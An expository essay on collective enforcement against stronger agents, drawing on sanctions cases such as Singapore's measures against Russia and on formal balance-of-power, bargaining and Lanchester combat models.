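# Can a Coalition Discipline an Agent Stronger Than Itself?

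## What would it mean to discipline an agent stronger than those who punish it?

Collective enforcement is the punishment of rule-breakers by other members of their own group, where no ruler or police force has authority over them all. States depend on it to enforce their rules against aggression. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of International Law*, international law has no system of enforcement comparable to a domestic one, and the traditional remedy was "self-help", in which a state acted on its own to enforce its rights. The weakness of this arrangement is that the rule-breaker may be stronger than everyone prepared to act against it.

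When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, many weaker states faced the problem of disciplining a stronger one. Under the United Nations Charter, as Wilson and Yao recount in *International Sanctions as a Primary Institution of International Society*, the Security Council can order states to cut off economic relations with an aggressor (Article 41) and can turn to armed force if that is not enough (Article 42). Russia is one of five great powers that can each veto such decisions. On 25 February, eleven of the Council's fifteen members voted for a resolution condemning the invasion and China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained, but Russia vetoed it.

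Three days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told parliament in his *Ministerial Statement on the Situation in Ukraine and its Implications* (2022) that Singapore would impose sanctions anyway. It would stop exports of items that Russia could use directly as weapons in Ukraine and block certain Russian banks. The journalist Bhavan Jaipragas reported that this was only the second time Singapore had sanctioned a foreign state without the Council's approval. Balakrishnan did not claim that the measures would push Russia out of Ukraine, and he warned that they would also hurt Singapore's businesses and citizens. His reason was that Ukraine, though much smaller than Russia, is much bigger than Singapore, so a world in which the strong take what they want would threaten Singapore's existence.

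A *norm* is a rule that the members of a group expect one another to keep and consider wrong to break. The *target* is the agent whose conduct the others want to punish or prevent, and an agent may be a state, a person or an AI system. The *coalition* is all the agents that could act together against the target. The *willing coalition* is the part that does act, and it can be much weaker than the whole. Eighty-two states co-sponsored the vetoed resolution, for example, but a state may sign a resolution and still be unwilling to take a much harder step, such as blocking a bank.

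A *sanction* is any cost that someone imposes because a rule was broken, from lost trade to war. Scholars disagree about how broadly to use the word. Wilson and Yao reserve "international sanctions" for penalties that states impose collectively and under the authority of an international organisation, which makes Singapore's measures against Russia a borderline case. Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2022) could cite a General Assembly resolution on aggression against Ukraine, which Singapore had co-sponsored, but such resolutions are not binding. Nossal (1989), in *International Sanctions as International Punishment*, requires only that a sanction respond to an act the sender regards as wrong and aim to punish. This wider sense is more useful here, since a coalition facing a very strong target often has no institution behind it. It still excludes costs imposed for other reasons, such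 as a tariff that hurts foreigners in order to protect domestic steelmakers.

Invasion is the gravest breach, but strong parties also get their way by threats. An *anti-coercion norm* is a shared rule to refuse the demands of agents who make threats, and to punish them. The European Union has written something close to one into law. Its Anti-Coercion Instrument is meant to deter economic coercion by outside countries and, if necessary, respond to it (Baker McKenzie, 2026). It was tested in January 2026, when the United States threatened eight European countries with extra tariffs for resisting an American takeover of Greenland. The rate was to be 10% from 1 February and 25% from 1 June (Bruegel, 2026). Euronews (2026) reported that the French president wanted to activate the instrument.

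The EU did not do so, then or later. According to Denar.mk's *Европската Унија разгледува нов трговски инструмент против Кина*, a Macedonian report that relays Politico, activation needs at least 15 member states with 65% of the EU's population. The Global Trade Policy Observatory's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion* shows why that is hard to reach. It compiles 27 public episodes of economic coercion against EU members since 2016, and in the broadest of them, seven states were directly targeted or especially exposed. The remaining votes have to come from governments that the threat has not touched and that may fear becoming the next target.

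### Defeating, hurting and withholding

Calling an agent "stronger" is ambiguous. A coalition may be able to defeat it, hurt it, or withhold something it needs, and an agent that easily resists one of these can still be vulnerable to another.

Defeating the target means overcoming its forces, so that its consent no longer matters. UC San Diego's *Outline of Lecture 8*, a teaching text on the use of force, calls this brute force and contrasts it with coercion, which leaves the choice with the opponent. If the target can beat all the members willing to fight, they cannot discipline it this way unless more members join. Even that fails if the target can beat the whole coalition at once, which is why an agent that holds more than half of all resources matters so much in balance-of-power models.

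Hurting an opponent is less demanding than defeating it. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *Arms and Influence* (1966), wrote that "the power to hurt is bargaining power", and he measured it by the suffering it can cause and how badly the victims want to avoid that suffering. A state that would lose every battle may still be able to wreck a few of its opponent's cities or make an occupation ruinous, and the opponent must then weigh that damage against what it would gain by winning. So a coalition can discipline a stronger target by hurting it, provided that the target cannot first destroy the coalition's means of doing so and that the coalition is willing to risk retaliation.

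Withholding works when the target depends on what is withheld, and a target's size is a poor guide to its dependence. In 2025 the United States raised tariffs on China, expecting concessions. China responded by tightening its restrictions on rare earth exports, which put Western factories and defence production under immediate pressure, and Washington retreated, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Stable decoupling*. China is itself powerful and was not enforcing a norm, but the episode shows how much leverage a single input can carry. If the target can buy the same thing from outside the coalition, withholding does it little harm, and each refuser has given up a sale. Singapore's measures were a form of withholding, and their force depended on how many other suppliers and financial centres did the same.

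### When a sanction deters, and when anyone will carry it out

Suppose that a target would gain G by breaking a rule. If it does, the others will with probability p impose a sanction that costs it H. Breaking the rule is then worth G − pH on average, and keeping it is worth nothing either way. The sanction deters when

pH > G.

This is the basic deterrence condition. It assumes the target weighs average gains and losses, and both p and G are the target's own estimates, so a coalition that underestimates how much the target wants the prize will set H too low. H includes only costs that the target could have avoided by complying.

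A coalition can also reduce the agent's expected gain. Nuclear Policy 101's *Deterrence* (2025), a set of lecture notes, credits the political scientist Glenn Snyder with the distinction between deterrence by punishment, which threatens a penalty, and deterrence by denial, which makes the act unlikely to succeed. If the attempt succeeds with probability q, the condition becomes pH > qG. Hurting and withholding raise H, while some ability to defeat the target lowers q, so that ability helps even when it falls well short of victory.

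A second condition concerns the punishers. Each of them must prefer carrying out the sanction to staying out, after counting what the target will do in return. For a given member this means

b > c + r,

where b is what its own participation adds to the result, as that member values it, c is the direct cost of taking part, and r is the expected loss from *countersanctions*, the costs that a target imposes on those who sanctioned it. This can be called the participation condition. The target's strength weighs most heavily here, in r. The timing also works against the punishers, since they make this choice when the violation has already happened and the threat has already failed.

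Suppose, for example, that a strong state would gain 60, in some common unit, by seizing a province. Five weaker states trade with it, and each can impose a loss of 20 on it by cutting off trade, so the total loss H is 100 if they all act. The strong state thinks there is a 0.8 chance that they all will, and otherwise expects no response. Its expected loss pH is then 80, which exceeds the gain of 60, so the threat should deter it.

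Now ask what the five would do if the province fell all the same. Cutting off trade costs a state 5, and the target hits each state that joins with a countersanction of 10. Every state that joins strengthens the norm a little, and that is worth 8 to each of the five, itself included. The payoffs to any one of them are:

| | The other four join | The other four stay out |
|---|---|---|
| It joins | 5 × 8 − 15 = 25 | 8 − 15 = −7 |
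| It stays out | 4 × 8 = 32 | 0 |

Each state is better off by 7 if it stays out, whatever the others do. So none of the five acts, even though each would get 25 from joint action and nothing if no one acts. A target that works this out will lower its estimate of p from 0.8 to zero and take the province. The deterrence condition therefore held only because the target's estimate of p was wrong.

Retaliation breaks the coalition here. Without the countersanction, a state would gain 8 − 5 = 3 by joining, and all five would join. Some members may also care more than others. Suppose two of them border the target and value each participant's support at 20. Those two will act, since 20 exceeds the cost of 15, but together they impose a loss of only 40 on the target, which still profits by keeping its prize of 60. This willing coalition fails because the other three states don't join.

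Payments can make joining worthwhile. If all five states pay 8 into a common fund beforehand, whether or not they later join, and the fund pays 8 to each state that does join, then joining adds 8 + 8 − 15 = 1 and the coalition holds. GTPO similarly proposes greater solidarity within the EU to cushion the members that bear a disproportionate share of the costs. Countersanctions usually cost the target something too, so its threat to impose them must also be credible. But the target has the advantage, because if the threat deters every state from joining, the target never has to carry it out.

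The problem changes if agents can bind themselves to a threat in advance, as a computer program might through code that others can read. Such an agent will carry out a sanction that it would otherwise drop when the time came. But the target may also be able to bind itself to retaliate, which could lead to a commitment race, in which each side hurries to bind itself first so that the other must yield.

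### What a sanction is for

Besides deterring violations, a coalition may want to reverse one that has already happened, or to mark it as wrong whatever the target does next.

To make an agent reverse an action, a coalition needs what Schelling called compellence, which means making an opponent do what it otherwise would not. Nuclear Policy 101 reports general agreement that compellence is substantially harder than deterrence. One reason appears in Nossal's study of the American sanctions that followed the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. Withdrawing under a public ultimatum would have meant a humiliating loss of face for the Soviet Union, which it could avoid by staying. Deterrence has a drawback too, because it is hard to know whether a threat was the cause when nothing happens, as the San Diego outline notes. The cause of a visible retreat can also be unclear. On 21 January 2026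 the American president dropped the Greenland tariffs (Boak, Weissert and Madhani 2026). By then the European Commission had declared itself ready to revive a €93 billion package of retaliatory tariffs, and the two sides had also been negotiating, so either could explain the change.

Several scholars treat marking a wrong as a purpose in its own right. Nossal cites James Lindsay, who listed five ends of sanctions: compliance, subversion, deterrence, international symbolism and domestic symbolism. He also cites Johan Galtung, who wrote of their "expressive function" of clearly signalling disapproval to everyone. Nossal goes further and argues for retribution, harm that the wrongdoer deserves for what it did. He found little sign that American officials expected the Soviet Union to leave Afghanistan, and he doubted that such limited measures could deter much. The officials spoke publicly mostly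 of making Moscow suffer for what it had done. He observes that retribution of this kind "always 'works'", because it succeeds as soon as it does harm.

That is also the weakness of the argument, because achieving a purpose that cannot fail does not show whether the target will change its conduct. Nossal quotes another sanctions scholar, Margaret Doxey, who noticed that policymakers like to call punishment the aim because it protects them from later accusations of failure. Wilson and Yao give a better reason to take marking seriously. They argue that a costly sanction shows which norms states care about most, stigmatises the violator and warns others off. In the numerical example, this benefit is the 8 that each participant adds for everyone, and it can justify a sanction even when the target keeps the province.

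The signal is less clear when states respond selectively, as they have. Nossal counts six occasions between 1975 and 1983 on which a state sent troops uninvited into another state and replaced its government by force, including the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the American invasion of Grenada. Judging by its responses, the American government thought only some of these were wrong. Wilson and Yao add that the great powers largely determine which principles international society will defend. The strongest agents therefore have a large influence on the content of a norm meant to restrain them.

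Coalitions also form for reasons unrelated to rules. *Balancing* is arming or allying against the strongest or most threatening power, and *bandwagoning* is siding with it. Many states do neither. Balancing can stop an aggressor, but it responds to the target's power or the danger it poses, so it may continue however well the target behaves. If the target faces the same opposition whether it keeps a rule or breaks it, that opposition gives it no reason to keep the rule. Balakrishnan distinguished Singapore's measures from this kind of opposition, telling parliament that "instead of choosing sides, we uphold principles" and that Singapore still valued its good relations with Russia. A target may not believe such an assurance, particularly when most of the states that sanction it are also its rivals.

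## Why does holding more than half of all resources matter in balance-of-power models?

The central idea of balance-of-power theory is that a weak state can survive beside a strong one without any shared rule, because other states have their own reasons to stop the strong one from growing. *System stability and the balance of power* (Niou, Ordeshook and Rose, 1989) quotes Quincy Wright's classic 1942 statement that the balance keeps every state convinced that aggression would meet "an invincible combination of the others". Wright's statement does not cover the case where one state is so strong that no combination of the others could beat it.

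Scholars long argued about the balance of power without agreeing on what the term meant. Van Belle (1998), in *Balance of Power and System Stability*, repeats a complaint that it might refer to a theory of conflict, a description of international systems, the aims of leaders or a recipe for peace. In 1986, Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook published a formal model of the balance of power, and R. Harrison Wagner published another. Both models use game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In both, the fate of the weaker states depends on whether any single state holds more than half of all resources in the system.

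### The rules of the model

In *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1986) model a group of states that divide a fixed stock of resources, R. A single number measures both a state's wealth and its ability to fight. Because R never changes, a state can gain only what others lose.

In these models, the side with more resources always wins a fight. It loses none of its own resources and can take everything the losers had. Two equal sides cannot defeat each other.

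Leaders want more resources, but they care more about their state's survival. Before they attack or join an alliance, they work out what position this would leave them in and what the other states would then do to them. Niou and Ordeshook call this foresight their critical assumption.

The states bargain through threats and counterthreats. In a threat, a group strong enough to win proposes to attack certain states and divide their resources in a stated way. The threatened states can respond by offering some of the attackers a better deal, either a different coalition or a direct transfer of resources. No authority enforces promises, so a state that helps in one attack may be its partners' next victim.

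Five definitions follow from these rules.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Winning coalition | A group whose members together hold more than R/2 |
| Minimal winning coalition | A winning coalition that would stop winning if any one member left |
| Essential state | A state that belongs to at least one minimal winning coalition |
| Near-predominant state | A state that holds exactly R/2 |
| Predominant state | A state that holds more than R/2 |

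A small state can still be essential to a winning coalition. Suppose three states hold 45, 45 and 10 units. The smallest can form a majority with either of the others, since 45 + 10 is more than half of 100. If four states hold 100, 90, 80 and 30, the smallest again has a tenth of the total, but no winning coalition needs it. Any two of the larger three hold more than half of the 300 units, while the smallest and any one of them hold at most 130.

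The models distinguish two kinds of stability. A system has *system stability* when every state can guarantee its own survival, and *resource stability* when every state can also keep what it has. Van Belle points out that a system with resource stability is frozen, and since no state can lose anything, none can disappear. A system can have system stability without resource stability if resources change hands but every state survives.

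### Which states survive

The first main result, Theorem 1, is that every state survives if and only if every state is essential. In a worked example of how a weak state can save itself, five states, A to E, hold 120, 50, 50, 40 and 40 units, so total resources R are 300 and half is 150. Every state is essential because A can win with any one of the others, even one holding 40 units (120 + 40 = 160).

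Suppose A and D plan to attack B and divide its resources. Together they hold 160 units, so B would lose even if C and E helped it. But B can give A 30 units before the attack. A then has 150, B has 20 and the others keep what they had.

A accepts because the payment gives it as much as it could have gained by attacking, without a war. D would never agree to a division that took A past 150, since A would then be stronger than all the others combined and could destroy D next. B has lost three-fifths of its resources, but it still exists.

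A also stops there. It would need a partner to take anything more, because the other four together now hold exactly as much as it does. Each possible partner can see that any further gain would make A predominant and that A would then have no reason to spare its helper, so no one joins.

The same reasoning works when no single victim has enough resources to win over an attacker alone. Suppose five states hold 60 each and three of them attack the other two. If one attacker deserted, the remaining two would hold only 120, less than half. The two victims could each transfer 45 to the deserter, raising it to 150 and keeping 15 each. The deserter would then have as much as it could have hoped for from the war. Victims can always do this against a minimal winning coalition, because such a coalition by definition needs every one of its members. When a larger coalition attacks a single essential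 state, meaning one that some winning coalition needs, the victim can try to assemble that coalition instead.

An inessential state has no such options. In the system of 100, 90, 80 and 30, the smallest state has nothing to offer that the others can't take. It cannot stop the danger by raising the largest state to half of all resources, as B did, because giving away everything it has would bring the largest to only 130, short of the 150 needed. The three larger states can destroy it without endangering themselves by taking 10 units each, which leaves them with 110, 100 and 90. Any two of them together still beat the third, so all three remain essential.

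This also shows why the number of states matters. If there are three and none has more than half of all resources, each is essential, however the resources are divided. With four or more, some may be inessential.

### At half, and just above it

By Theorem 2, the distribution of resources is itself stable only if one state holds exactly half. The five-state example reached such a distribution when A had 150. A coalition that attacks one of the other states without A's help has less than 150, so it is not a winning coalition. The other four states together have exactly 150, which is not enough to defeat A. Every winning coalition must therefore include A. But A would join only if it gained resources, and any gain would make it predominant, so no other state would agree to be its partner.

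Resources can change hands at every other distribution. If the largest state has less than half, some winning coalition can threaten a state, which will give up resources to survive. In the initial five-state system, for example, every state was safe from destruction, but B could still lose 30 units.

If the largest state holds more than half of all resources, the others cannot save even themselves. Suppose five states hold 160, 50, 40, 30 and 20 units. The four smaller states have 140 together. They cannot tempt away the largest state's allies, because it needs none, and bribing it is useless because it can take everything anyway. It ends up with all 300 units, whatever the others do. A sanction deters when pH > qG. Here the largest state's attack is certain to succeed, so q is 1, and the losing side cannot harm it, so H is 0. The condition therefore fails for any positive gain G.

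The safest distribution in the model is therefore one unit away from the most dangerous. With 150 units A cannot safely take anything from anyone, but with 151 it can take everything. While A is at 150, the others are protected because none of them wants to supply the extra unit and be destroyed along with the rest. A's behavior at half does not show whether it wants to conquer the whole system or is content with what it has. Above half, A is dangerous only if it wants to conquer.

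### What stops an ally from taking too much

D's insistence that A must not pass 150 raises the question of what prevents A from taking more than they agreed once the fighting has begun. Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, studies this using a game in *extensive form*, which sets out who moves when and what each player knows at that point. Every state sees what the others have done before it chooses, and no promise binds anyone.

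In an example with three states, K, L and M hold 40, 35 and 25 units of resources. K and L attack M, which has to decide where to direct its forces. If M fights K, L meets no resistance and steadily absorbs M's resources. Once L has taken 15 units, it holds 50, exactly half of the total, and K and M together hold the other half. If L takes any more, it will be able to destroy both of them.

K therefore has a reason to stop attacking M and join it against L before that happens. L can foresee this, so it holds back, and M survives with part of its resources. How much M keeps depends on how fast an unopposed attacker can absorb resources and how long the others need to redirect their forces. Wagner attaches little importance to the exact amount, which follows from somewhat artificial assumptions. More generally, victims survive partly because their attackers cannot trust one another over the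 spoils. Wagner mentions the conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union over the division of Germany after the Second World War as a possible example.

Wagner's rules do not allow the payment that saved B. Niou and the political scientist Robert Powell each pointed out to him that M would lose less by giving L just enough to reach half. Wagner replied that this works only if K cannot respond before the transfer is complete. If K can make a counteroffer and L tries to exploit M's offer, M and K will prefer to join forces against L. The two models set the same limit on what L can get, but differ on whether L reaches it by payment or is stopped by the prospect of a new coalition.

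Wagner finds that systems of two, three, four or five states can all be stable when one state's gain is another's loss, and that a system of three is the most stable in a well-defined sense. Each kind of system he studies has at least one distribution of resources that produces peace as well as survival, and the more stable of these distributions are unequal. This fits Theorem 2, in which only a state with exactly half of all resources can freeze the system. Both results count against the intuition that states are safest when they are equal.

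Wagner's most surprising result is his argument that states may become less secure if they get better at making binding agreements. If K and L could sign an enforceable treaty to split M's 25 units so that neither passed 50, K would have no reason to fear L and M would lose its protection. The political scientist William Riker had cast doubt on the stability of such systems in his 1962 theory of coalitions, but Wagner traces the fault in Riker's argument to its assumption that coalition partners can enforce their agreements. A device that binds punishers to carry out their threats may also allow a group of predators to divide a victim without quarrelling, and whether the weak gain from it depends on who uses it first and for what.

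### What a norm could add below half

B survived by giving 30 units to a state that had threatened it. The model's balance of power therefore prevents the strongest state from destroying the others but lets it profit from coercion. It also encourages a victim to enrich the strongest state, since the victim becomes safe once that state holds half of all resources. An anti-coercion norm would require B to refuse and the others to support B, so it would serve a purpose even in a system where every state is essential.

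The norm would matter even more to inessential states, which the balance does not protect. In *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1990) study the balance of power alongside *collective security*, under which all states are to act against any aggressor, even if the victim is of no use to them as an ally. They rebuilt their theory as an extensive-form game with no outside enforcement of agreements, and asked when either arrangement would preserve every state's sovereignty. Niou and Ordeshook (1989) had already used a game of this type to restate the debate between realism, which stresses competition among self-interested states, and neoliberalism, which gives more room to cooperation and institutions.

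The system of 100, 90, 80 and 30 shows how such an arrangement could sustain itself. Suppose everyone expects that if a state threatens another, all the rest will attack it and divide its resources. The largest state asks the one with 90 to help it take the smallest state's 30 units. By helping, the state with 90 could get a share of 30. If it instead joins the states with 80 and 30 in punishing the proposer, it gets a share of 100, and the three punishers outweigh the proposer two to one. The state with 90 therefore gains more by punishing, so the largest state has a reason not to propose the attack.

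Such an arrangement is an *equilibrium*, meaning that no state gains by departing from it alone. It may still fail if two states depart together. If the states with 100 and 90 trust each other and both ignore the rule, they hold 190 against 110, and nobody can punish them. The same distribution of resources also permits the ordinary balance-of-power outcome, in which the larger states divide the smallest. Which outcome occurs depends on what the states expect of one another, and the norm gives each state a reason to expect the others to punish a violation instead of joining it.

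In 1994, Niou and Ordeshook applied this reasoning to alliances, in a model where members punish those who defect. An alliance relying on its own strength can do this only if the other members together are stronger than the defector. If A, with 120 units, allied with B and D, who have 90 between them, B and D could not punish A for breaking its word. They would need C or E as well, either of which would take them past 120. A member can therefore be too strong for its own allies to punish while still weaker than everyone else combined.

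The others cannot discipline a predominant state, one with more than half of all resources, by force. If it holds 160 of 300 units, their punishment fails even if all of them keep the rule perfectly, so no set of expectations among them can change the result. The state might still obey a norm because it agrees with it or because it wants something the others can refuse to supply. But the model includes only force, not values or trade, so it cannot rule out these other ways of binding a predominant state.

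Niou and Ordeshook concluded that anarchy yields stability in at least one world, though an abstract one. *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (1990), a working-paper version, compares that world to the frictionless planes that physics teachers use to introduce their subject. The proof refutes the claim that self-interest alone can never protect sovereign states, but it does not show that real states calculate in this way. Van Belle later approached that question by having people play a simulated version of the model over the internet.

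### The assumptions that put the line at half

The threshold is R/2, half of all resources, because these models assume that the larger side always wins. A state with 51% of the resources is sure to beat all the others united, while one with 49% is sure to lose. If the smaller side sometimes won, a state's chances would improve gradually with its share, with no sudden jump at half.

The assumption that the winners of a war lose nothing is just as important. It means that a losing coalition lacks what Schelling called the power to hurt. Four states with 140 units might do enough damage that the state with 160 would rather leave them alone, but in the model it always wins without losses. The assumption also makes the participation condition, b > c + r, too easy to meet. Those who join share the spoils, while c and r are both zero because the winners lose nothing and the losers cannot retaliate.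 States in the model are therefore much less tempted to leave punishment to others than the five states that would have lost trade by defending the province.

The model also assumes that resources change hands without damage. A conqueror gains everything the loser had, so a state that can take everything has every reason to do so. In reality, a conqueror may destroy factories, drive away skilled people or face years of resistance, and might prefer to trade with a weaker neighbour. Niou and Ordeshook's foresight assumption requires accurate information. D refuses to help A gain more than half because it knows exactly how much A holds. If D underestimated A's resources by a few units, it could help create a predominant state by mistake.

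Ordeshook, Niou and Rose loosen some of these assumptions in the rest of their 1989 book. They add war costs, geography and economies that grow at different speeds. Uneven growth can give a state that is falling behind a motive for preventive war.

The assumption that bears most directly on collective punishment is that the others can all combine and that their strengths simply add up. States do not always do this. Some stay out, and those that join may coordinate badly or keep most of their forces at home. Let s be the target's share of all resources, and let f be the fraction of the others' strength that they actually bring to bear. The target can then defeat everyone who acts against it if

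s > f(1 − s), which is the same as s > f/(1 + f).

If all of the others' strength is available against the target (f = 1), the threshold is half of all resources, as in the model. If only half of their strength is available, a target with more than a third of all resources can defeat those who resist it. If a quarter is available, the target needs more than a fifth. A, with 120 of the 300 units, is not predominant, and the four others united would beat it easily, but it is stronger than B and C if they have to fight alone.

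A target needs half of all resources to be safe from a coalition of everyone else, but it may need much less if it faces only the states willing to join. In the models, every state has a strong reason to join before it is too late, because each foresees that it could be the next victim. Whether a real coalition uses its full strength depends on whether its members also foresee this and whether they think it is safe to wait.

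## Does the threshold survive when fighting is costly, uncertain or piecemeal?

Niou and Ordeshook's threshold at half depends on their rule that the larger side always wins. Economists who study conflict usually assume the smaller side can win. They use a *contest success function*, a formula that turns the resources each side commits into its chance of winning.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, starts from the most common one, which Gordon Tullock had devised to study competition for political favours. If the target commits a and its opponents commit b, the target wins with probability

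p = a^m / (a^m + b^m).

Here p is the target's chance of winning, whereas in the deterrence condition it was the chance of a sanction. The exponent m measures how strongly an advantage in resources affects the chance of winning. At m = 1, a side with 60% of the committed resources wins 60% of the time, and at higher values of m it wins more often.

Suppose a target holding 180 of 300 units attacks everyone else at once, and the winner takes all 300. The table compares what the target would get on average with what it already has, both for this target and for one with a bare majority of 151. The figures are illustrative calculations using this formula, not Hirshleifer's own results.

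| m | Chance that a target with 180 units wins | Its average gain before war costs | Average gain of a target with 151 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | −15 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 69% | 28 | 1 |
| 4 | 84% | 71 | 3 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 120 | 149 |

At m = 1, the target has a 60% chance of winning all 300 units, which is worth exactly the 180 it started with, so any cost of war makes the attack a loss. At m = 2, the attack pays if war costs the target less than about 28 units. A target that starts with 151 units would gain only one unit on average, so almost any cost would deter it. The rule that the larger side always wins is the limit as m grows without bound, as Hirshleifer points out, and the sudden jump at half appears only in that limit.

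Half keeps some of its importance. For every m above 1, a target holding more than half gains on average by attacking everyone else if war is free. The cost of war raises that threshold. If m is 2 and war costs the target 20 units, the target gains from attacking only if it holds between about 171 and 278 units, because above 278 there is too little left to win. A cost of more than about 45 units would deter a target of any size. A coalition that would probably lose may therefore still be safe if it can make its defeat costly enough.

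These averages also give no extra weight to being destroyed. At m = 2, the target with 180 units has a 31% chance of being destroyed. Leaders who put survival first, as Niou and Ordeshook assume leaders do, might refuse that gamble even though they would gain from it on average.

The right value of m depends on the kind of fighting. In *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025), values above 1 represent conventional war and values below 1 represent guerrilla war, in which extra resources bring a less than proportional advantage. So a target might easily defeat its neighbours' armies and then struggle to hold their territory. The value also matters over time, because a state that wins one war enters the next with more resources. Hirshleifer (2000), in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, therefore expects a single state to dominate in the long run unless advantages in force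 count for relatively little.

Hirshleifer also doubted that the ratio formula fits every war. He thought an army gains most from extra troops when it goes from slightly fewer than its enemy to slightly more, whereas the ratio formula puts the largest gain earlier, when the army is further behind. His alternative makes the chance of winning depend on the difference between the two forces. He thought it suited wars in which the losers can find refuge, information is poor and the victors tire, so that even a side that does not resist may keep something. Under this formula the chances still change gradually, but they change fastest when each side has half the total strength, so a small error about who is stronger matters most near that point.

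### When a strong state already has what it could win

At m = 1, the target with 180 units stays at peace because it already holds as much as it could expect to win. *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell 1996) builds a theory of war on this comparison. In its model, two states bargain over a territory, and each can accept the other's offer, make a counteroffer or attack. War is costly and its outcome is uncertain. Powell calls a state dissatisfied if it expects more from war, net of its costs, than it has now. At most one of the two can be dissatisfied, because war cannot on average leave both with more.

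If each state knows what war would cost the other, they never fight. The satisfied state gives up just enough territory that the other has no reason to attack. This avoids war, but the other state has still gained territory through coercion. War becomes possible when the satisfied state does not know the other's costs. A generous offer would certainly prevent an attack, but a smaller one saves territory if the other state accepts it, so the satisfied state often offers less and risks war.

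Let d be the gap between a state's chance of winning a war and its present share of the territory. Powell assumes that each state thinks the other's cost of war is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and the value of the whole territory. The probability of war is then d − d² for gaps up to one half, and one quarter for larger gaps. For example, a state that would win 90% of the time and holds 90% of the territory has no reason to fight, so the probability of war is zero. If it held only half, d would be 0.4 and the probability would be 24%. The probability is also 24% if two equally strong states divide the territory 90 to 10, but in that case the state with 10% is the one that may attack. Different assumptions about costs would change these percentages, but war would still be least likely when benefits match power.

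This result contradicts both the scholars who held that war is least likely when power is evenly divided and those who held that it is least likely when one state is much stronger. Powell shows that each side had noticed a real effect. A weaker opponent is more willing to accept any given demand, but a stronger state demands more. Some statistical studies had found equal power safer, some had found it more dangerous and some had found no relation. Powell suggests that they disagreed because they left out the existing division of benefits, but he did not test this explanation and admitted that he had no good way to measure that division.

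A strong state may therefore keep the peace because it is satisfied, even if no coalition could punish it. An anti-coercion norm has a harder task because it must protect what weak states could not defend alone, which maintains a gap between the distribution of benefits and the distribution of power. In Powell's terms, a coalition can help by fighting alongside the victim, which lowers the strong state's chance of winning, or by raising the cost of war. If the lowest cost that either state might face is greater than the gap, neither attacks. But Powell's model contains only two states, so it cannot show whether the coalition would form.

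It also assumes that a transfer of territory makes neither state stronger. In the balance-of-power example, by contrast, the 30 units that B gave to A made A as strong as all the others together. Wagner (1994), in *Peace, War, and the Balance of Power*, identifies this as one of the two assumptions that matter most in the dispute over how the distribution of power affects war. The other is how many states the outcome of a war would affect. Writers had by then argued that equality of power prevents war, that inequality prevents it, and that neither matters. Wagner argues that each claim follows from some plausible set of premises, so which one is correct depends on the situation. Giving in to a strong state's demand for an apology does not help it fight the next war, but giving up a province full of arms factories does, and the victim then has less reason to expect that the strong state will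 honour the agreement.

### Fighting one at a time

In the contest above, the 120 units fought as a single force. The British engineer F. W. Lanchester explained in *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916) what happens to a side that divides its forces. He called his result the N-square law.

Suppose equally good soldiers shoot at each other from a distance, and each can aim at any opponent. An army of 100 facing an army of 50 has half as many guns firing at it as its opponent does, and it spreads its losses over twice as many soldiers. At first, it therefore loses soldiers at a quarter of its opponent's rate, as a proportion of its size. Fighting strength thus grows with the square of numbers, which is Lanchester's law. Unlike the contest formula with m = 2, this law implies that the stronger side always wins.

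Suppose, again for illustration, that a target with 100 soldiers faces three rivals with 50 each. If the rivals fight together, their strength is 150², or 22,500, against the target's 100², or 10,000. They destroy the target and have about 112 soldiers left, because the difference between the squares of the two sides' numbers stays constant during the battle. If they fight one at a time, the target destroys all three, although together they began with 50% more soldiers. The target has about 87 soldiers left after the first battle, 71 after the second and 50 after the third.

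If the target fights the three rivals one at a time, their 150 soldiers are only as effective as about 87 fighting together. The fraction f of their strength that they bring to bear is therefore about 0.58, and a target with about 37% of all soldiers can beat them. For n equal rivals who fight one at a time, f is 1/√n, so nine such rivals would lose to a target with just over a quarter of all soldiers. Coordination can matter more than total strength, and a target can try to prevent it by making peace with some rivals while it attacks another. The danger is greater if the target can also take the resources of those it defeats, as in Niou and Ordeshook's model, because it then grows stronger with each war it wins.

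The advantage of fighting together disappears if soldiers can fight only one opponent each, as in a line of spearmen, because strength then grows in proportion to numbers. The target would lose 50 soldiers to each of the first two rivals and have none left for the third.

The evidence for the square law is mixed. Major-General David Henderson, who directed British military aeronautics, praised it in his preface to Lanchester's book, but warned that war has too many conflicting factors for exact science to govern it. In *Concentration and Asymmetry in Air Combat*, Horwood, MacKay and Price (2014) tested the law against data from several air campaigns. They found that air combat did not follow it, and that numbers affected attackers and defenders differently. The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester Equations* describes another objection, from Brian McCue, who shows that the exact result the law predicts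 is one of the least likely. Commanders have good reasons to avoid dividing their forces, but the figures above probably overstate the penalty for doing so in many real wars.

### Allies who distrust each other

Even allies who fight at the same time may hold back, each hoping that the other will do more. Niou and Zeigler (2019), in *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*, model two allies facing a third state. Each of the three chooses how much of its resources to turn into fighting strength and keeps the rest. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of total fighting strength. If the allies win, they divide the loser's remaining resources in proportion to what each contributed. With some probability, however, the alliance collapses and all three fight one another.

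Suppose the three states are equally rich and the allies trust each other completely. By Niou and Zeigler's formulas, the allies spend only about 30% of their resources on fighting, while the lone state spends 74%. The allies win just 44% of the time, although they own two-thirds of the resources. If there is an even chance that the alliance will collapse, they spend 46%, and the lone state loses 56% of the time. Distrust makes the allies spend more because each may need its weapons against the other, so relying on a partner's effort becomes dangerous.

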